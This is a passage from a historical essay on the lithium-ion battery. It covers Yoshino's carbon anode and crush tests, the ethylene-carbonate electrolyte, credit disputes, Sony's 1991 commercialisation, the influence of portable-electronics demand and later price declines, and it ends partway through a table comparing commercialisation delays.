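J. J. Auborn and Y. L. Barberio at Bell Laboratories independently built another lithium-ion cell at about the same time. They also used a lithium cobalt oxide cathode and assembled the cell in its discharged state. The electrolyte was lithium hexafluorophosphate in propylene carbonate, and the anode was molybdenum dioxide (MoO2) instead of carbon.

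The Bell Labs cell gave only 1.8 V, compared with 3.4 V for the cell with a coke anode. If each unit of molybdenum dioxide takes one lithium ion, the Bell Labs cell needs about 12 g of active material per ampere-hour, slightly less than the cobalt oxide and coke cell. It would therefore store about 150 Wh per kilogram of active material, compared with about 270 for the coke cell. By 1986 at least two laboratories had combined Goodenough's cathode with an empty host, and carbon's low potential gave Yoshino's version a higher voltage.

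### The falling-weight test

Removing the lithium metal should have made the battery safer, but Yoshino did not know by how much. No regulations covered testing such a battery, so his group adapted more than ten tests used for similar products. The researchers first considered testing it on a riverbank near their laboratory, but they did not expect the local authority to give the permission they needed. Asahi Kasei's explosives division let them use its test site in the mountains of southern Japan.

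In one test in 1986, researchers dropped a steel weight on two types of battery. The one with a lithium metal anode began to burn intensely 20 seconds after the impact. The one with a carbon anode and cobalt oxide cathode showed no sign of danger an hour after being crushed.

The two batteries behaved very differently, but this was not a controlled comparison. The caption to Yoshino's photographs describes the lithium-metal battery as disposable, and he does not give either battery's size or state of charge. Crushing a cell also differs from charging and discharging it for months, which had made Moli's cells dangerous. Still, crushing brings the electrodes into contact, as a dendrite does, and the test showed that such a short circuit does not necessarily set a carbon anode on fire.

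In a talk reported by the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan, Yoshino said he doubted that anyone would have mass-produced lithium-ion batteries if his team's tests had failed.

Yoshino also worked on protection against overheating. The Japan Prize foundation's profile of him describes his separator, a very thin porous sheet of polyethylene. If the cell gets too hot, the sheet melts and its pores close, which stops the flow of ions before the cell can explode. The cell needed this protection because charged cobalt oxide could still release oxygen, even though the carbon anode had removed one cause of fires.

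### How ethylene carbonate made graphite usable

Coke avoided the solvent problem, but graphite could hold twice as much lithium. To use graphite, researchers had to find a solvent that would leave its sheets intact.

The answer was ethylene carbonate, one of the solvents Harris had studied in 1958. Its molecule matches that of propylene carbonate but lacks a side group of one carbon and three hydrogen atoms. Battery researchers had preferred propylene carbonate because it stays liquid down to about −49 °C. Pure ethylene carbonate is solid below 36 °C, so battery makers have to mix it with a thinner liquid.

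Rosamaría Fong, Ulrich von Sacken and Jeff Dahn showed in 1990 that ethylene carbonate suppresses the splitting of graphite and lets it take up lithium reversibly. They worked at Moli Energy and submitted their paper on 11 October 1989, two months after the NTT phone caught fire. Researchers at the Japanese company Sanyo also found that graphite worked in electrolytes based on ethylene carbonate.

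Ethylene carbonate also breaks down on graphite, but its breakdown products form a compact film, the solid electrolyte interphase, whereas those of propylene carbonate form a loose deposit that sticks poorly. The compact film lets lithium ions through and blocks electrons. It also keeps solvent out of the graphite, so the ions have to shed the solvent molecules around them before they enter.

The film does not protect graphite at first. Besenhard, Winter and colleagues, in *Filming mechanism of lithium-carbon anodes in organic and inorganic electrolytes*, charged graphite in a mixture of ethylene carbonate and dimethoxyethane and checked whether the crystals expanded. At around 0.8 V they found compounds of graphite, lithium and solvent, the products of co-intercalation. Some solvent therefore enters the graphite even in a good electrolyte, and the film has to form quickly enough to limit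 the damage.

Forming the film uses up lithium on the first charge. Since a cobalt oxide cathode supplies no surplus lithium, this loss permanently lowers the cell's capacity. The film must then stay intact, because even a slow, steady reaction with the solvent would use up too much lithium.

*History of the lithium-ion battery* calls the beneficial film a lucky discovery, since side reactions usually harm a battery. Nobody had predicted that such a small change to the solvent would matter so much. Zhao and colleagues later got graphite to work with propylene carbonate by mixing in similar solvents that had longer side chains. The graphite held about 310 mAh/g with an efficiency of 99.95%. By the formula for cycle life in cells without surplus lithium, that efficiency would allow about 600 cycles.

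Asahi Kasei came close to pairing graphite with ethylene carbonate early on. Its 1985 patent lists ethylene carbonate among many possible solvents, and by 1986 Yoshino's group had a cell whose electrolyte contained it. But the graphite test in the patent used propylene carbonate, and the patent rejects highly crystalline carbon in general. The test result was correct for propylene carbonate, but it did not justify ruling out graphite with other solvents.

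Sony's first anode was coke, which worked with propylene carbonate, so the first lithium-ion product did not need ethylene carbonate. Sony then raised the specific energy of its cells from 80 to 120 Wh/kg by switching to hard carbon, which is even more disordered than coke. The third generation used graphite and reached 155 Wh/kg. Graphite also kept the voltage steadier during discharge, which suited phones that stopped working below 3 V.

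### Who deserves credit for the anode?

Goodenough and Yoshino disagree about where the carbon anode came from. Goodenough says in his Nobel lecture that Yazami and Touzain reported in 1982 that lithium could be inserted into graphite without forming dendrites, and that Yoshino soon realised he could pair this electrode with cobalt oxide. Yoshino says the carbon anode grew out of polyacetylene. He says the first cell would not have existed without three discoveries: Kenichi Fukui's theory of how electrons behave in chemical reactions, Shirakawa's polyacetylene and Goodenough's cathode. He does not include Yazami's experiment.

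Yoshino had given the same explanation before the Nobel Prize. In *Development of Lithium Ion Battery and Recent Technology Trends*, he, Otsuka and colleagues trace the battery to research on polyacetylene and say the focus then moved to carbon because it has the same kind of mobile electrons. Asahi Kasei likewise describes the 1985 design as a change from polyacetylene to carbon.

The technical record supports Yoshino on the main point. His carbon was not the graphite that Yazami had used, and graphite failed completely in his own test. Goodenough's citation is also wrong. It leads to a 1983 paper on graphite compounds with nickel chloride, fluoroborate and potassium ions. The Yazami, in *List of Publications of Rachid Yazami*|

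 entry for the lithium experiment is a different paper from the same year, "A reversible graphite-lithium negative electrode for electrochemical generators".

Yoshino may still have known about the work on graphite. His patent treats a graphite anode for lithium as an obvious idea, and discusses a Japanese patent application for one and a 1970 paper by A. N. Dey on how strongly such anodes react with electrolytes. By 1985 the idea of storing lithium in carbon was common knowledge among specialists, but they lacked a carbon that survived in a practical liquid electrolyte.

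The Japan Prize foundation notes that Alan MacDiarmid of the University of Pennsylvania had applied for patents on polyacetylene anodes, and Hironosuke Ikeda of Sanyo on graphite anodes, in 1980 and 1981. It credits Yoshino with the polyethylene separator and the aluminium foil behind the cathode, and says his greatest achievement was proving that the whole system worked. This undervalues his finding about disordered carbon, which neither MacDiarmid nor Ikeda had anticipated.

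Prize committees have also disagreed about who deserves credit. IEEE (2012), the engineers' professional body, gave its Medal for Environmental and Safety Technologies to Goodenough, Yazami and Yoshino for developing the lithium-ion battery. The 2019 Nobel Prize, which at most three people can share, went to Goodenough, Whittingham and Yoshino. Yazami has a strong claim to having shown that graphite can work reversibly, and Yoshino to having made the first carbon anode that worked in a practical lithium-ion cell.

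## How did Sony turn the parts into a product?

By 1986 Asahi Kasei had a laboratory cell with a carbon anode and a cobalt oxide cathode, but it had never manufactured a rechargeable battery. According to prog.world's *Who invented the lithium-ion battery*, it had no machines for coating electrodes or winding them into a can, so its researchers could make only crude prototypes. Sony already made batteries and camcorders, and between 1987 and 1991 its engineers worked out how to mass-produce a cell with the same chemistry.

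### Two hundred cells from Boston

Isao Kuribayashi, a research manager at Asahi Kasei, looked for outside help to build a proper cell. He found Battery Engineering, a small firm in a converted truck garage in Boston that made unusual batteries for fighter jets, missile silos and drilling rigs. In June 1986 he and a colleague arrived there unannounced with the cathode mixture, the anode mixture and the electrolyte in three cans. They asked Nikola Marincic, a co-founder, to turn the contents into C-size cells, a standard size for torches.

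Marincic charged $30,000 and did not ask where the materials came from. Two weeks later the visitors flew home with 200 cells. The story comes from Kuribayashi's book and a 2020 interview with Marincic. Until then, even Marincic's employees did not know what they had helped to make.

The Boston cells showed that a specialist could assemble the new battery in a standard can with existing tools. Making millions of cells safely, at a price customers would pay, was a much larger task, and Asahi Kasei's directors were still reluctant to enter an unfamiliar business.

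### What passed between Asahi Kasei and Sony

Sony had been in the battery business since 1975, when it formed Sony-Eveready with the American company Union Carbide. The partners dissolved the venture in April 1986 and it became Sony Energytec, according to *Corporate Info*, a history from Murata, which later bought Sony's battery business. Sony could now pursue rechargeable lithium batteries alone. Union Carbide had been reluctant to work on them, according to an unsigned timeline, *A brief history of Li-ion batteries*.

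According to prog.world, Kuribayashi visited Sony's camcorder division on 21 January 1987 and rolled one of the Boston cells across the conference table. The Asia Business Daily's *Asahi Kasei Struggles with Commercialization*, which also draws on his book, dates the demonstration to October 1987. The companies met several times, so the two dates may refer to different meetings.

The companies give different accounts of what followed. Sony's corporate history, as summarised by The Asia Business Daily, describes six approved research projects, monthly reviews that eliminated them one by one, and a researcher who finally shouted, "We did it!" This account does not mention Asahi Kasei. A Sony technical handbook likewise attributes the battery to "entirely novel concepts".

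On the other side, Yoshino writes in his book that Sony and Asahi Kasei jointly developed a battery for 8 mm video cameras, and Kuribayashi writes in his that scientists visited each other's laboratories. But prog.world reports that Sony proposed a collaboration and Asahi Kasei refused. Yoshino may have meant these visits rather than a formal project. When Sony announced its product, Asahi Kasei's researchers obtained some of the cells and found cobalt oxide and carbon inside. Yoshino wrote that he did not know exactly how Sony had developed them, but that Sony was certainly the first to commercialise the battery.

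Sony's claim that its concepts were novel is hard to accept when it comes to the chemistry. Goodenough's group had published the cathode in 1980, and Asahi Kasei had applied for a patent on the combination with carbon in 1985. But the similarity does not prove that Sony learned the design at the meetings. Patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months, so anyone could probably have read Asahi Kasei's by mid-1987. Sony had also filed its own cathode patents in July 1980.

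The two versions are easiest to reconcile if Sony already had several lithium projects and the demonstration helped it choose among them. A working cell in a standard can was stronger evidence than a patent. The unsigned timeline supports this reading, since it records a non-disclosure agreement in 1987, after which Sony concentrated on Asahi Kasei's design. But the timeline is a weak source, and the agreement needs better confirmation.

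Sony phoned the Harwell laboratory in 1989 and asked for a licence to Goodenough's patent. Sony later sublicensed the patent to more than two dozen other Asian manufacturers, according to prog.world. That would explain how Nishi could call Sony's licence exclusive even though competitors soon sold similar cells.

### Where to put the lithium

Yoshio Nishi, who led Sony's development team, had joined the company in 1966 hoping to work on semiconductors. He spent eight years on fuel cells and twelve on materials for audio equipment before he moved to batteries. Flavell-While reports in *Yoshio Nishi*, a 2011 profile in The Chemical Engineer, that Sony's sales staff protested against the project. Many battery companies told Nishi that lithium-ion was premature and that nickel–metal hydride would come next.

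Nishi's team wanted to avoid lithium metal, so it had to decide which part of the cell would supply the lithium ions. Graphite filled with lithium beforehand worked well but was impractical to mass-produce. The team then rejected the electrolyte as a source because the cell could not hold enough liquid.

The electrolyte could not supply enough lithium for a practical cell. A litre of typical electrolyte contains about one mole of lithium ions, enough for 26.8 Ah, so supplying 1 Ah would take at least 37 millilitres. That is more than twice the volume of a whole 18650 cell, the size that later became common in laptops. The lithium therefore had to come from the cathode, and lithium cobalt oxide could supply it. Yoshino had reached the same design by starting with a lithium-free anode and looking for a cathode to suit it.

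### Making the cobalt oxide safer

The established process for lithium cobalt oxide was to heat cobalt oxide and lithium carbonate at 950 °C. The overall reaction is:

2Co3O4 + 3Li2CO3 + ½O2 → 6LiCoO2 + 3CO2

This produced a very fine powder with a large surface area. If something crushed or short-circuited the cell, all the particles in one area could react at once and, in the worst case, set the battery on fire.

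Nishi's team needed larger particles. They bound the raw materials into granules with a solution of polyvinyl alcohol, a water-soluble plastic that acts as a glue, and added slightly more lithium carbonate than the reaction requires. Firing these granules produced the larger particles.

The best grain size is a compromise between surface area and diffusion time. Round grains of diameter d and density ρ have a surface area per gram of 6/(ρd), so grains ten times as wide have a tenth of the surface per gram, but lithium takes a hundred times as long to diffuse through them. The table uses illustrative sizes, a density of 5.0 g/cm³ and the diffusion rate that the Oxford group measured.

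| Grain diameter | Surface area | Time for lithium to diffuse from centre to surface |
|---|---|---|
| 1 micrometre | 1.2 m²/g | about 0.5 seconds |
| 10 micrometres | 0.12 m²/g | about 50 seconds |
| 100 micrometres | 0.012 m²/g | about 83 minutes |

A manufacturer could therefore make the powder much coarser, up to a point, and still charge a cell in an hour or two.

### Choosing and making the carbon

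Nishi's team ruled out graphite because it broke down in propylene carbonate. They considered ethylene carbonate instead, but concluded that no added solvent would keep it liquid at room temperature, which later batteries showed was wrong.

The alternatives were soft carbon, such as coke, and hard carbon. Soft carbon turns into graphite at very high temperatures, but hard carbon does not, because strong bonds hold its small stacks of sheets in place at all angles. Flavell-While writes that soft carbon expands as it takes up lithium, which harms the cell's performance. Hard carbon avoids this and can hold more lithium than graphite under the right conditions.

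In the laboratory, the researchers heated hard carbon to 1,100–1,200 °C and then ground it to the required particle size. The heated material was extremely hard, so for full-scale production they decided to grind the carbon before heating it. The powder made this way was much less active and barely stuck to polyvinylidene fluoride, the plastic binder that holds the particles together and fixes them to the metal foil.

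Sony discovered this on the day of the production line's opening ceremony. Nishi skipped the ceremony and shut himself in the laboratory to look for a fix, and an improved binder solved the problem. The problem probably came from the surface of the grains. Grinding after heating exposes fresh carbon that a binder can attach to, while heating after grinding can remove the chemical groups that help it stick.

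Flavell-While tells this story before describing the 1991 launch, but the first commercial cells had coke anodes, so the production line was probably for Sony's second generation of cells, which used hard carbon.

Nishi later regretted the choice of hard carbon. He told the London seminar covered by New Electronics that "we took the wrong route". His team had concentrated on how much charge each gram of anode could hold. It should also have considered volume, average voltage, the voltage at which devices stop working, and the share of lithium lost on the first charge.

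If an anode holds 10% more charge but lowers the cell's voltage by 10%, the cell stores slightly less energy, since 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Hard carbon is also less dense than graphite, at about 1.5 g/cm³ against 2.25, so even with 10% more capacity per gram, it would hold about a quarter less charge in the same volume. Sony's customers moved to graphite anodes.

### Foils, salt and magnetic tape

Organic electrolytes conduct much less well than the water-based ones in older batteries, so a lithium-ion cell needs thin electrodes with a large area. For example, a cell that delivers 1 ampere at no more than 2 milliamperes per square centimetre needs at least 500 cm² of electrode. A strip 5 cm wide and coated on both sides would have to be half a metre long. According to the French technical publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur, Sony coated both sides of thin metal foils and wound them into a spiral.

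Sony already made magnetic tape. A tape factory mixes magnetic powder with a binder and a solvent, spreads the mixture on a long plastic film, dries it and cuts it into strips. An electrode factory does much the same with battery powders and metal foil. The online digest 1440, summarising an article in IEEE Spectrum, reports that the rise of the compact disc had left Sony with surplus tape-making equipment. Managers in the battery division realised that the same lines could make electrode sheets, which workers could then stack with a separator, cut to size and wind into "jelly rolls". Reusing the lines saved Sony the cost of new machines, and most makers of cylindrical cells still coat and wind their electrodes this way.

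The foil behind the cathode had to survive at nearly 4 V against lithium, where many metals dissolve into the electrolyte. Copper starts to dissolve at about 3.4 V, so it works behind the anode but not behind the cathode. Aluminium is light and cheap, but by its standard potential it should dissolve at about 1.4 V. It survives at 4 V only if a protective film covers it.

The salt in the electrolyte largely determines whether that film lasts. Yoshino's 1985 cell used lithium perchlorate, which contains no fluorine. By 1986 Asahi Kasei had changed to lithium tetrafluoroborate, and its researchers found that the fluorine-containing salt protected the aluminium. Sony's first product used lithium hexafluorophosphate, which also contains fluorine. This salt reacts with traces of water to form hydrofluoric acid, so the factory has to keep the electrolyte very dry.

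Aluminium foil would not have worked at the anode. At the low potential there, aluminium forms an alloy with lithium, as it did in Exxon's watch battery, and the swelling would destroy a thin foil.

### Four safety devices

Replacing lithium metal removed the main cause of dendrites, but the solvents and the lithium-filled carbon could still burn. Sony's engineers added several protections, each for a different stage or kind of failure.

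The first was a separator whose pores closed when the cell overheated, like the one Yoshino had developed.

A second device protected the cell against external short circuits, such as one caused by a metal object lying across the terminals. All current leaving the cell passed through an element whose resistance rises steeply with temperature, so the current fell as the element warmed up. The device could not stop a short between the electrodes inside the cell, because that current never reaches the terminals.

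Overcharging usually produces gas. Sony fitted the cathode lead with a mechanical link that broke when pressure rose inside the can, which stopped the charging current. If the pressure kept rising, a vent released the gas before the can could burst.

An internal short remained the hardest failure to stop. A separator whose pores close can limit the short by blocking the ions that let the rest of the cell feed it. Coarser cobalt oxide also helped by slowing the reactions that followed. The protections also depended on the designers of devices and chargers. Techniques de l'Ingénieur notes that the manufacturer supplied limits for temperature, current and voltage, and Nishi recalled that battery engineers used to accompany sales staff to explain those limits to customers.

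Manufacturers later recalled millions of batteries after phones and laptops caught fire. Nishi blamed the fires on price competition, which pushed engineers towards cheaper materials and faster production, and on device designers who ignored the specifications.

### The cell that Sony sold

| Property | Sony's first lithium-ion cell |
|---|---|
| Cathode | Lithium cobalt oxide on aluminium foil |
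| Anode | Coke on copper foil |
| Electrolyte | Lithium hexafluorophosphate in propylene carbonate |
| Maximum charging voltage | 4.1 V |
| Specific energy | About 80 Wh/kg |
| Energy density | About 200 Wh/L |
| Shape | Spiral of electrodes in a cylindrical metal can |

Sony later rated its cells at a nominal 3.6 V, close to their average voltage during discharge. The 4.1 V charging limit kept the cathode from losing too much lithium.

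Some histories also credit Sony with developing the 18650 cell in 1991, although Panasonic claims to have done so in 1994. The number refers to the cell's size, 18 mm across and 65.0 mm long. At the energy density of Sony's first product, a cell of this size would store about 3.3 Wh, or 0.9 Ah at 3.6 V, and weigh about 41 g. By 1994 Sony was also selling flat cells, including one for computers that measured 14 by 34 by 48 mm.

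Sony's handbook and most histories date the first commercial release to 1991. But according to a 1994 Sony press release, reproduced in Pen Based Computing's *Sony Expands Line-Up of Lithium-Ion Batteries for Portable Computing*, the company announced the technology in 1990 and began mass production in 1992. Both accounts could be right if Sony began sales at a modest scale in 1991, before mass production.

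The first product to use the battery was Sony's CCD-TR1, an 8 mm camcorder, according to The Asia Business Daily. Murata says Sony's cells were also first used in mobile phones in 1991. Asahi Kasei entered the market through a joint venture with Toshiba, in 1992 by its own account and in 1993 according to prog.world. Asahi Kasei also licensed its technology to more than ten battery makers, according to FCCJ.

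Sony popularised the name "lithium-ion" in its advertising for Handycam camcorders. The name distinguished its battery from the lithium-metal batteries that Moli had recalled in 1989.

### Discovery and engineering

Most of what Sony added was engineering. Its staff knew what they wanted from each part and could search for it with established methods, such as making granules, testing binders or fitting a vent. The grinding order had a surprising effect, but only on one production process, and a better binder solved the problem.

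The main discoveries came earlier and from other laboratories. Nobody could have been sure beforehand that cobalt oxide would survive losing half its lithium, or that a disordered carbon would work where graphite failed. A smaller discovery of the same kind was that fluorine-containing salts protect aluminium. Without it, the cathode would have needed a heavier or more expensive foil. The closing separator is harder to classify because it was an invention that relied on a familiar fact, that polyethylene melts.

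Prize committees have made a similar distinction. The Draper Prize, a leading engineering award, went to Goodenough, Nishi, Yazami and Yoshino in 2014, according to Murata's *Even a Nobel Prize! The history of the spread of lithium-ion batteries*. Nishi did not share the 2019 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and he criticised the decision.

Engineering could still decide who reached the market first. Dahn's group at Moli found an electrolyte that protected graphite, and graphite became the better anode, but Yoshino's group had a commercial design years earlier. Yoshino had been looking for a replacement for lithium metal since 1981, while Moli had built its factory around it. Coke also worked as an anode in the solvent that battery makers already used. When Dahn's group submitted its graphite paper in October 1989, Sony's engineers had been working on their product for about two years.

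## How much did demand for portable electronics matter?

Sony made portable devices and could sell lithium-ion batteries inside them, so it had a reason to finish developing the battery. Exxon had lacked that reason in the 1970s. Buyers of camcorders and phones needed far less stored energy than buyers of electric cars, and would pay far more for each watt-hour. Their demand helps explain when the battery went on sale and why it later became cheap. It explains less about why the battery took so long to develop, because other companies were already trying to sell lithium-metal cells to the same customers.

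### Cars in the 1970s, cameras in the 1980s

The oil crisis of 1973 made governments and oil companies interested in electric cars, but few people bought them. The American firm Sebring-Vanguard sold a few thousand of its small CitiCar, which ran on lead–acid batteries. A battery for an ordinary car would have needed to store tens of kilowatt-hours, survive years of frequent recharging and compete with petrol on cost.

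Yoshino says demand for a new rechargeable battery really grew in the early 1980s, when portable electronics became popular. Many of these devices were hard to carry. The "shoulder phones" of the mid-1980s, for example, weighed around 3 kg and hung from a strap.

The first lithium-ion prices show how much the two markets differed. In *Factors Affecting U.S. Production Decisions*, a study for the US government based on interviews with more than 40 people in the industry, Brodd (2006) gives a 1991 price of $3.17 per watt-hour, or $3,170 per kilowatt-hour. Elsewhere he puts the launch price higher, at almost $4 per watt-hour.

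At that price, a cell of the common 18650 size, which stored about 3.3 Wh, cost about $10, a small part of the price of a camcorder. A car with a 20 kWh battery would have needed about 6,000 of these cells, at a cost of $63,000 and a weight of about 250 kg. The car would also have worn them out sooner. If a cell lasts 500 cycles, it will last almost ten years in a camcorder recharged once a week, but less than a year and a half in a car recharged every night.

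Nishi told Flavell-While that he first expected the battery to go into cassette players, MiniDisc players and home video cameras. According to Asian Scientist's *Akira Yoshino* (2021), the first users were mostly early adopters and video-camera enthusiasts. Sony offered the battery to computer makers two or three years after the launch, and phone makers soon followed.

### Competing with nickel

Most portable devices of the 1980s used nickel–cadmium batteries. Nickel–metal hydride batteries, which replace the toxic cadmium with an alloy that stores hydrogen, came onto the market shortly before lithium-ion. The table gives typical energy figures for nickel cells of the period and average prices calculated from Brodd's worldwide sales figures for 2000.

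| | Nickel–cadmium | Nickel–metal hydride | Sony's first lithium-ion cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average voltage | 1.2 V | 1.2 V | 3.6 V |
| Specific energy | 40–50 Wh/kg | 50–60 Wh/kg | About 80 Wh/kg |
| Energy density | 100–150 Wh/L | 150–200 Wh/L | About 200 Wh/L |
| Average price per cell of this type in 2000 | $0.93 | $1.02 | $5.52 |

Lithium-ion was clearly lighter than either nickel battery, but at first it took up only slightly less space than nickel–metal hydride. This helps explain why Sony's sales staff had opposed the project and other battery companies had called lithium-ion premature.

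Battery companies had reasons to prefer nickel–metal hydride. Batteries International reports that it took only four years to develop, partly because manufacturers could make it on their nickel–cadmium equipment. It also had the same voltage as nickel–cadmium, so device makers could switch without redesigning their products. Lithium-ion needed a new factory, a different charger and a circuit to protect it from overcharging. According to Brodd, Sony, Sanyo and Matsushita (which owned the Panasonic brand) each invested about $150 million in production facilities.

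The sceptics were right about the next few years. Most of the first handheld phones used nickel–metal hydride, and Jiji Press' *吉野さん「IT革命と生まれ育つ」* quotes Yoshino as saying that lithium-ion did not sell at all for about three years. In 2000, manufacturers still sold more than twice as many nickel–metal hydride cells as lithium-ion cells, but the lithium-ion cells brought in $2.9 billion and the nickel–metal hydride cells $1.3 billion.

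### Why a change in chips tipped the phone market

In his Nobel lecture, Yoshino attributes lithium-ion's success in phones to a change in their chips. The first generation of mobile phones was analogue and used 5.5 V chips, so each phone needed five nickel cells in series or two lithium-ion cells. The digital phones that followed used 3 V chips, so they needed three nickel cells or only one lithium-ion cell. Murata describes the same change but compares lithium-ion with nickel–cadmium, which has almost the same voltage as nickel–metal hydride.

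The lower voltage reduced the number of cells needed with both kinds of battery, and the ratio between the two counts rose only from 2.5 to 3. The larger benefit was that a phone could now run on a single lithium-ion cell.

Two cells in series never have exactly the same capacity, so a charger that measures only their combined voltage can overcharge one while the other is still charging. Nickel cells can turn a moderate overcharge into heat, but overcharging damages lithium-ion cells and may set them on fire. A two-cell lithium-ion battery therefore needs a circuit that monitors each cell. With one cell, the designer could leave out the second can, the connections and the extra monitoring.

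A single cell also wasted less energy, because a simple voltage regulator turns any voltage above what the chips need into heat. The table shows this loss, estimated from the cells' average voltages, and the cost of each battery at average prices in 2000.

| Chips | Battery | Average voltage | Energy lost in the regulator | Cost of cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 V | Five nickel–metal hydride | 6.0 V | 8% | $5.10 |
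| 5.5 V | Two lithium-ion | 7.2 V | 24% | $11.00 |
| 3 V | Three nickel–metal hydride | 3.6 V | 17% | $3.10 |
| 3 V | One lithium-ion | 3.6 V | 17% | $5.50 |

At 5.5 V, the regulator would have cancelled part of lithium-ion's advantage in stored energy, but at 3 V both batteries lost the same share of their energy. The extra cost of choosing lithium-ion also fell, from about $5.90 per phone to about $2.50. These figures are rough because the prices cover cells of every size and come from a few years after the change.

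Chip makers lowered the voltage for their own reasons, and battery makers benefited. Smaller transistors cannot withstand high voltages, and the energy a digital circuit uses each time it switches is proportional to the square of the voltage. Going from 5.5 V to 3 V cuts that energy by about 70%.

Other things changed at about the same time. Between 1991 and 1995, the price of lithium-ion cells per watt-hour fell by 46%, and their energy density rose by a third. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Japan’s role in developing the lithium ion battery industry* reports that Panasonic began making the cells at scale three years after Sony. In a talk published by Japan's Ministry of Finance, Yoshino says the market took off in 1995 and links this to the computing boom symbolised by Windows 95. Laptops needed several cells whichever type of battery they used, so the chip voltage explains the switch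 in phones much better than the switch in computers.

### Sales and prices after 1991

Brodd's figures show how quickly the battery improved once companies were making it in quantity. The prices are not adjusted for inflation.

| Year | Price per Wh | Energy density | Cells made worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | $3.17 | 213 Wh/L | – |
| 1993 | $2.09 | 261 Wh/L | – |
| 1995 | $1.71 | 283 Wh/L | 32 million |
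| 1997 | $0.95 | 305 Wh/L | 196 million |
| 1999 | $0.54 | 358 Wh/L | 383 million |
| 2001 | $0.33 | 448 Wh/L | 530 million |

Ziegler and Trancik (2020) combined many such records in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* and adjusted them for inflation. They estimate that the price of lithium-ion cells per kilowatt-hour fell by about 97% between 1991 and 2018. The most recent figure, from the research firm BloombergNEF, is an average of $117 per kilowatt-hour for a complete battery pack in 2026, up 5% from the year before (Kothari, *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*).

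Ziegler and Trancik also measured the learning rate, the percentage by which the price falls each time cumulative production doubles. For lithium-ion cells, it was about 20% between 1992 and 2016. At that rate, a tenfold increase in cumulative production roughly halves the price.

Growing sales surely helped make the battery cheaper, through larger factories and more experience, but the data cannot show by how much. Production, patents and time all increased together, so the fall in price correlates closely with each of them. The price fell by about 13% a year, and by 40% with each doubling of the number of patents.

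Portable electronics also influenced what manufacturers improved. Phone makers cared about space as well as price, so Ziegler and Trancik also calculated the price per unit of energy divided by energy density, which fell by 17% a year. They suggest that prices might have fallen faster without the need to make cells more compact.

The car market came much later. Toyota's Prius, the first mass-produced hybrid, went on sale in 1997 with nickel–metal hydride batteries. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence says the car industry considered the lithium-ion batteries of the time too prone to explosion. According to Yoshino, cars overtook portable electronics as a market for lithium-ion only in 2017, measured by the energy capacity sold. That was forty years after Exxon showed its cells at the electric vehicle show in Chicago. By then the cells for the 20 kWh car, which would have cost $63,000 in 1991,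 cost roughly $2,000 in the same money. Buyers of camcorders, phones and laptops had paid for most of the production that accompanied this fall in price.

### Was demand an enabling component?

An enabling component is a part without which a technology cannot work at all. Demand does not meet this definition, because Asahi Kasei's cell worked in 1986, before anyone was buying it, and Sony's worked during the years when it hardly sold.

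A weaker but more plausible claim is that no company would have built a factory for the battery without portable electronics. Exxon had found customers only for tiny watch cells and was soon trying to license its technology. Asahi Kasei's directors hesitated to enter the battery business even after their researchers had a working cell. Sony could start with its own camcorders, so it had a use for the battery before any other device maker agreed to buy it.

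But the market that persuaded Sony to invest was small. Yoshino told DNP, a Japanese printing company, that today's spread of mobile devices was unimaginable when he began his research in 1981. The companies that built the first factories could not have been counting on billions of smartphones.

It also mattered who the customers were. Duracell and Energizer sold disposable batteries worldwide, and both started lithium-ion programmes around 1992. But Brodd found that they had little contact with the designers of portable devices, most of whom worked for Japanese companies that also made batteries. Duracell tried to sell laptop makers a small range of standard battery packs, but failed because each maker wanted a pack that fitted its own design.

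Energizer built a lithium-ion factory in Florida in 1997. Just before production was to start, the world price dropped so sharply that the company could buy Japanese cells for less than it would cost to make its own. It abandoned the project, and Duracell then ended its own lithium-ion effort. Rapid growth in demand did not help these companies, because their Japanese competitors had started earlier and were already cutting prices.

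The lithium-metal batteries of the 1980s are the best test of what demand alone could do. Moli Energy had a large customer, ample funding and plans to make 20 million cells a year. For comparison, the whole lithium-ion industry made 32 million in 1995. Money and customers were therefore available for a light rechargeable battery by the late 1980s. Moli failed because its anode was unsafe, and more orders would only have put more unsafe cells into use.

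Demand may even have prolonged the work on lithium metal. A company in a hurry to supply phone makers had good reason to choose the design that seemed closest to production, which in the mid-1980s was a lithium-metal cell.

If camcorders and mobile phones had sold as well in 1980 as they did in 1990, battery companies would have had a stronger reason to license the cobalt oxide cathode that Goodenough's group published in June 1980 and to look for an anode. Petroleum coke worked in the usual solvent and was already a common industrial product, so they would not have needed a new material. With more laboratories searching, one might have discovered that coke worked in a year or two instead of five.

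Sony took about four years to turn the laboratory cell into a product. At that pace, a company that started in 1980 and found the anode at once could have sold a lithium-ion battery in about 1984 at the earliest. If it had spent two years searching for the anode, the battery would have gone on sale in about 1986. A market in 1980 could therefore have brought the battery forward from 1991 by perhaps five years, and seven at most.

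Even five years may be too optimistic. Most of the new money in 1980 would probably have gone into lithium-metal cells, as it did a few years later, because no phone battery had yet caught fire in public. The first result might have been an earlier recall of those cells.

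## How long was the delay, and which missing part caused it?

The delay was between 6 and 18 years, depending on where the count starts. Sony's cell went on sale in 1991, 18 years after Whittingham proposed a rechargeable lithium battery with an intercalation cathode and 6 years after Yoshino's group applied for a patent on its carbon anode. The most important missing part was a safe rechargeable anode. But all the essential parts existed by 1985, so the last third of the 18 years went into turning them into a product.

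| Starting point | Year | Years until Sony's product |
|---|---|---|
| Whittingham's proposal | 1973 | 18 |
| Whittingham's paper on a working cell | 1976 | 15 |
| Armand's proposal of two host electrodes | about 1978 | about 13 |
| Oxford paper on lithium cobalt oxide | 1980 | 11 |
| Yoshino's cell with a plastic anode | 1983 | 8 |
| Yoshino's patent application for a carbon anode | 1985 | 6 |

Counting from 1973 includes the whole effort to build a rechargeable lithium battery, with the years spent on failed designs, while counting from 1985 includes only the development of a known design. Reddy and colleagues trace the fundamental work to the 1970s but still call the time between laboratory and factory "rather short".

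### How long other technologies took

Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, traced 13 technologies from invention to widespread use. They generally dated invention to the first laboratory test of a prototype, and market introduction to the year customers could first buy the product. They dated widespread use to when the number of units in use, or installed capacity for power stations, first reached 20% of its peak.

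| Technology | Invention | Market introduction | Widespread use | Years to market | Years in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car (US) | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 23 | 69 |
| Video cassette recorder (UK) | 1956 | 1975 | 1983 | 19 | 27 |
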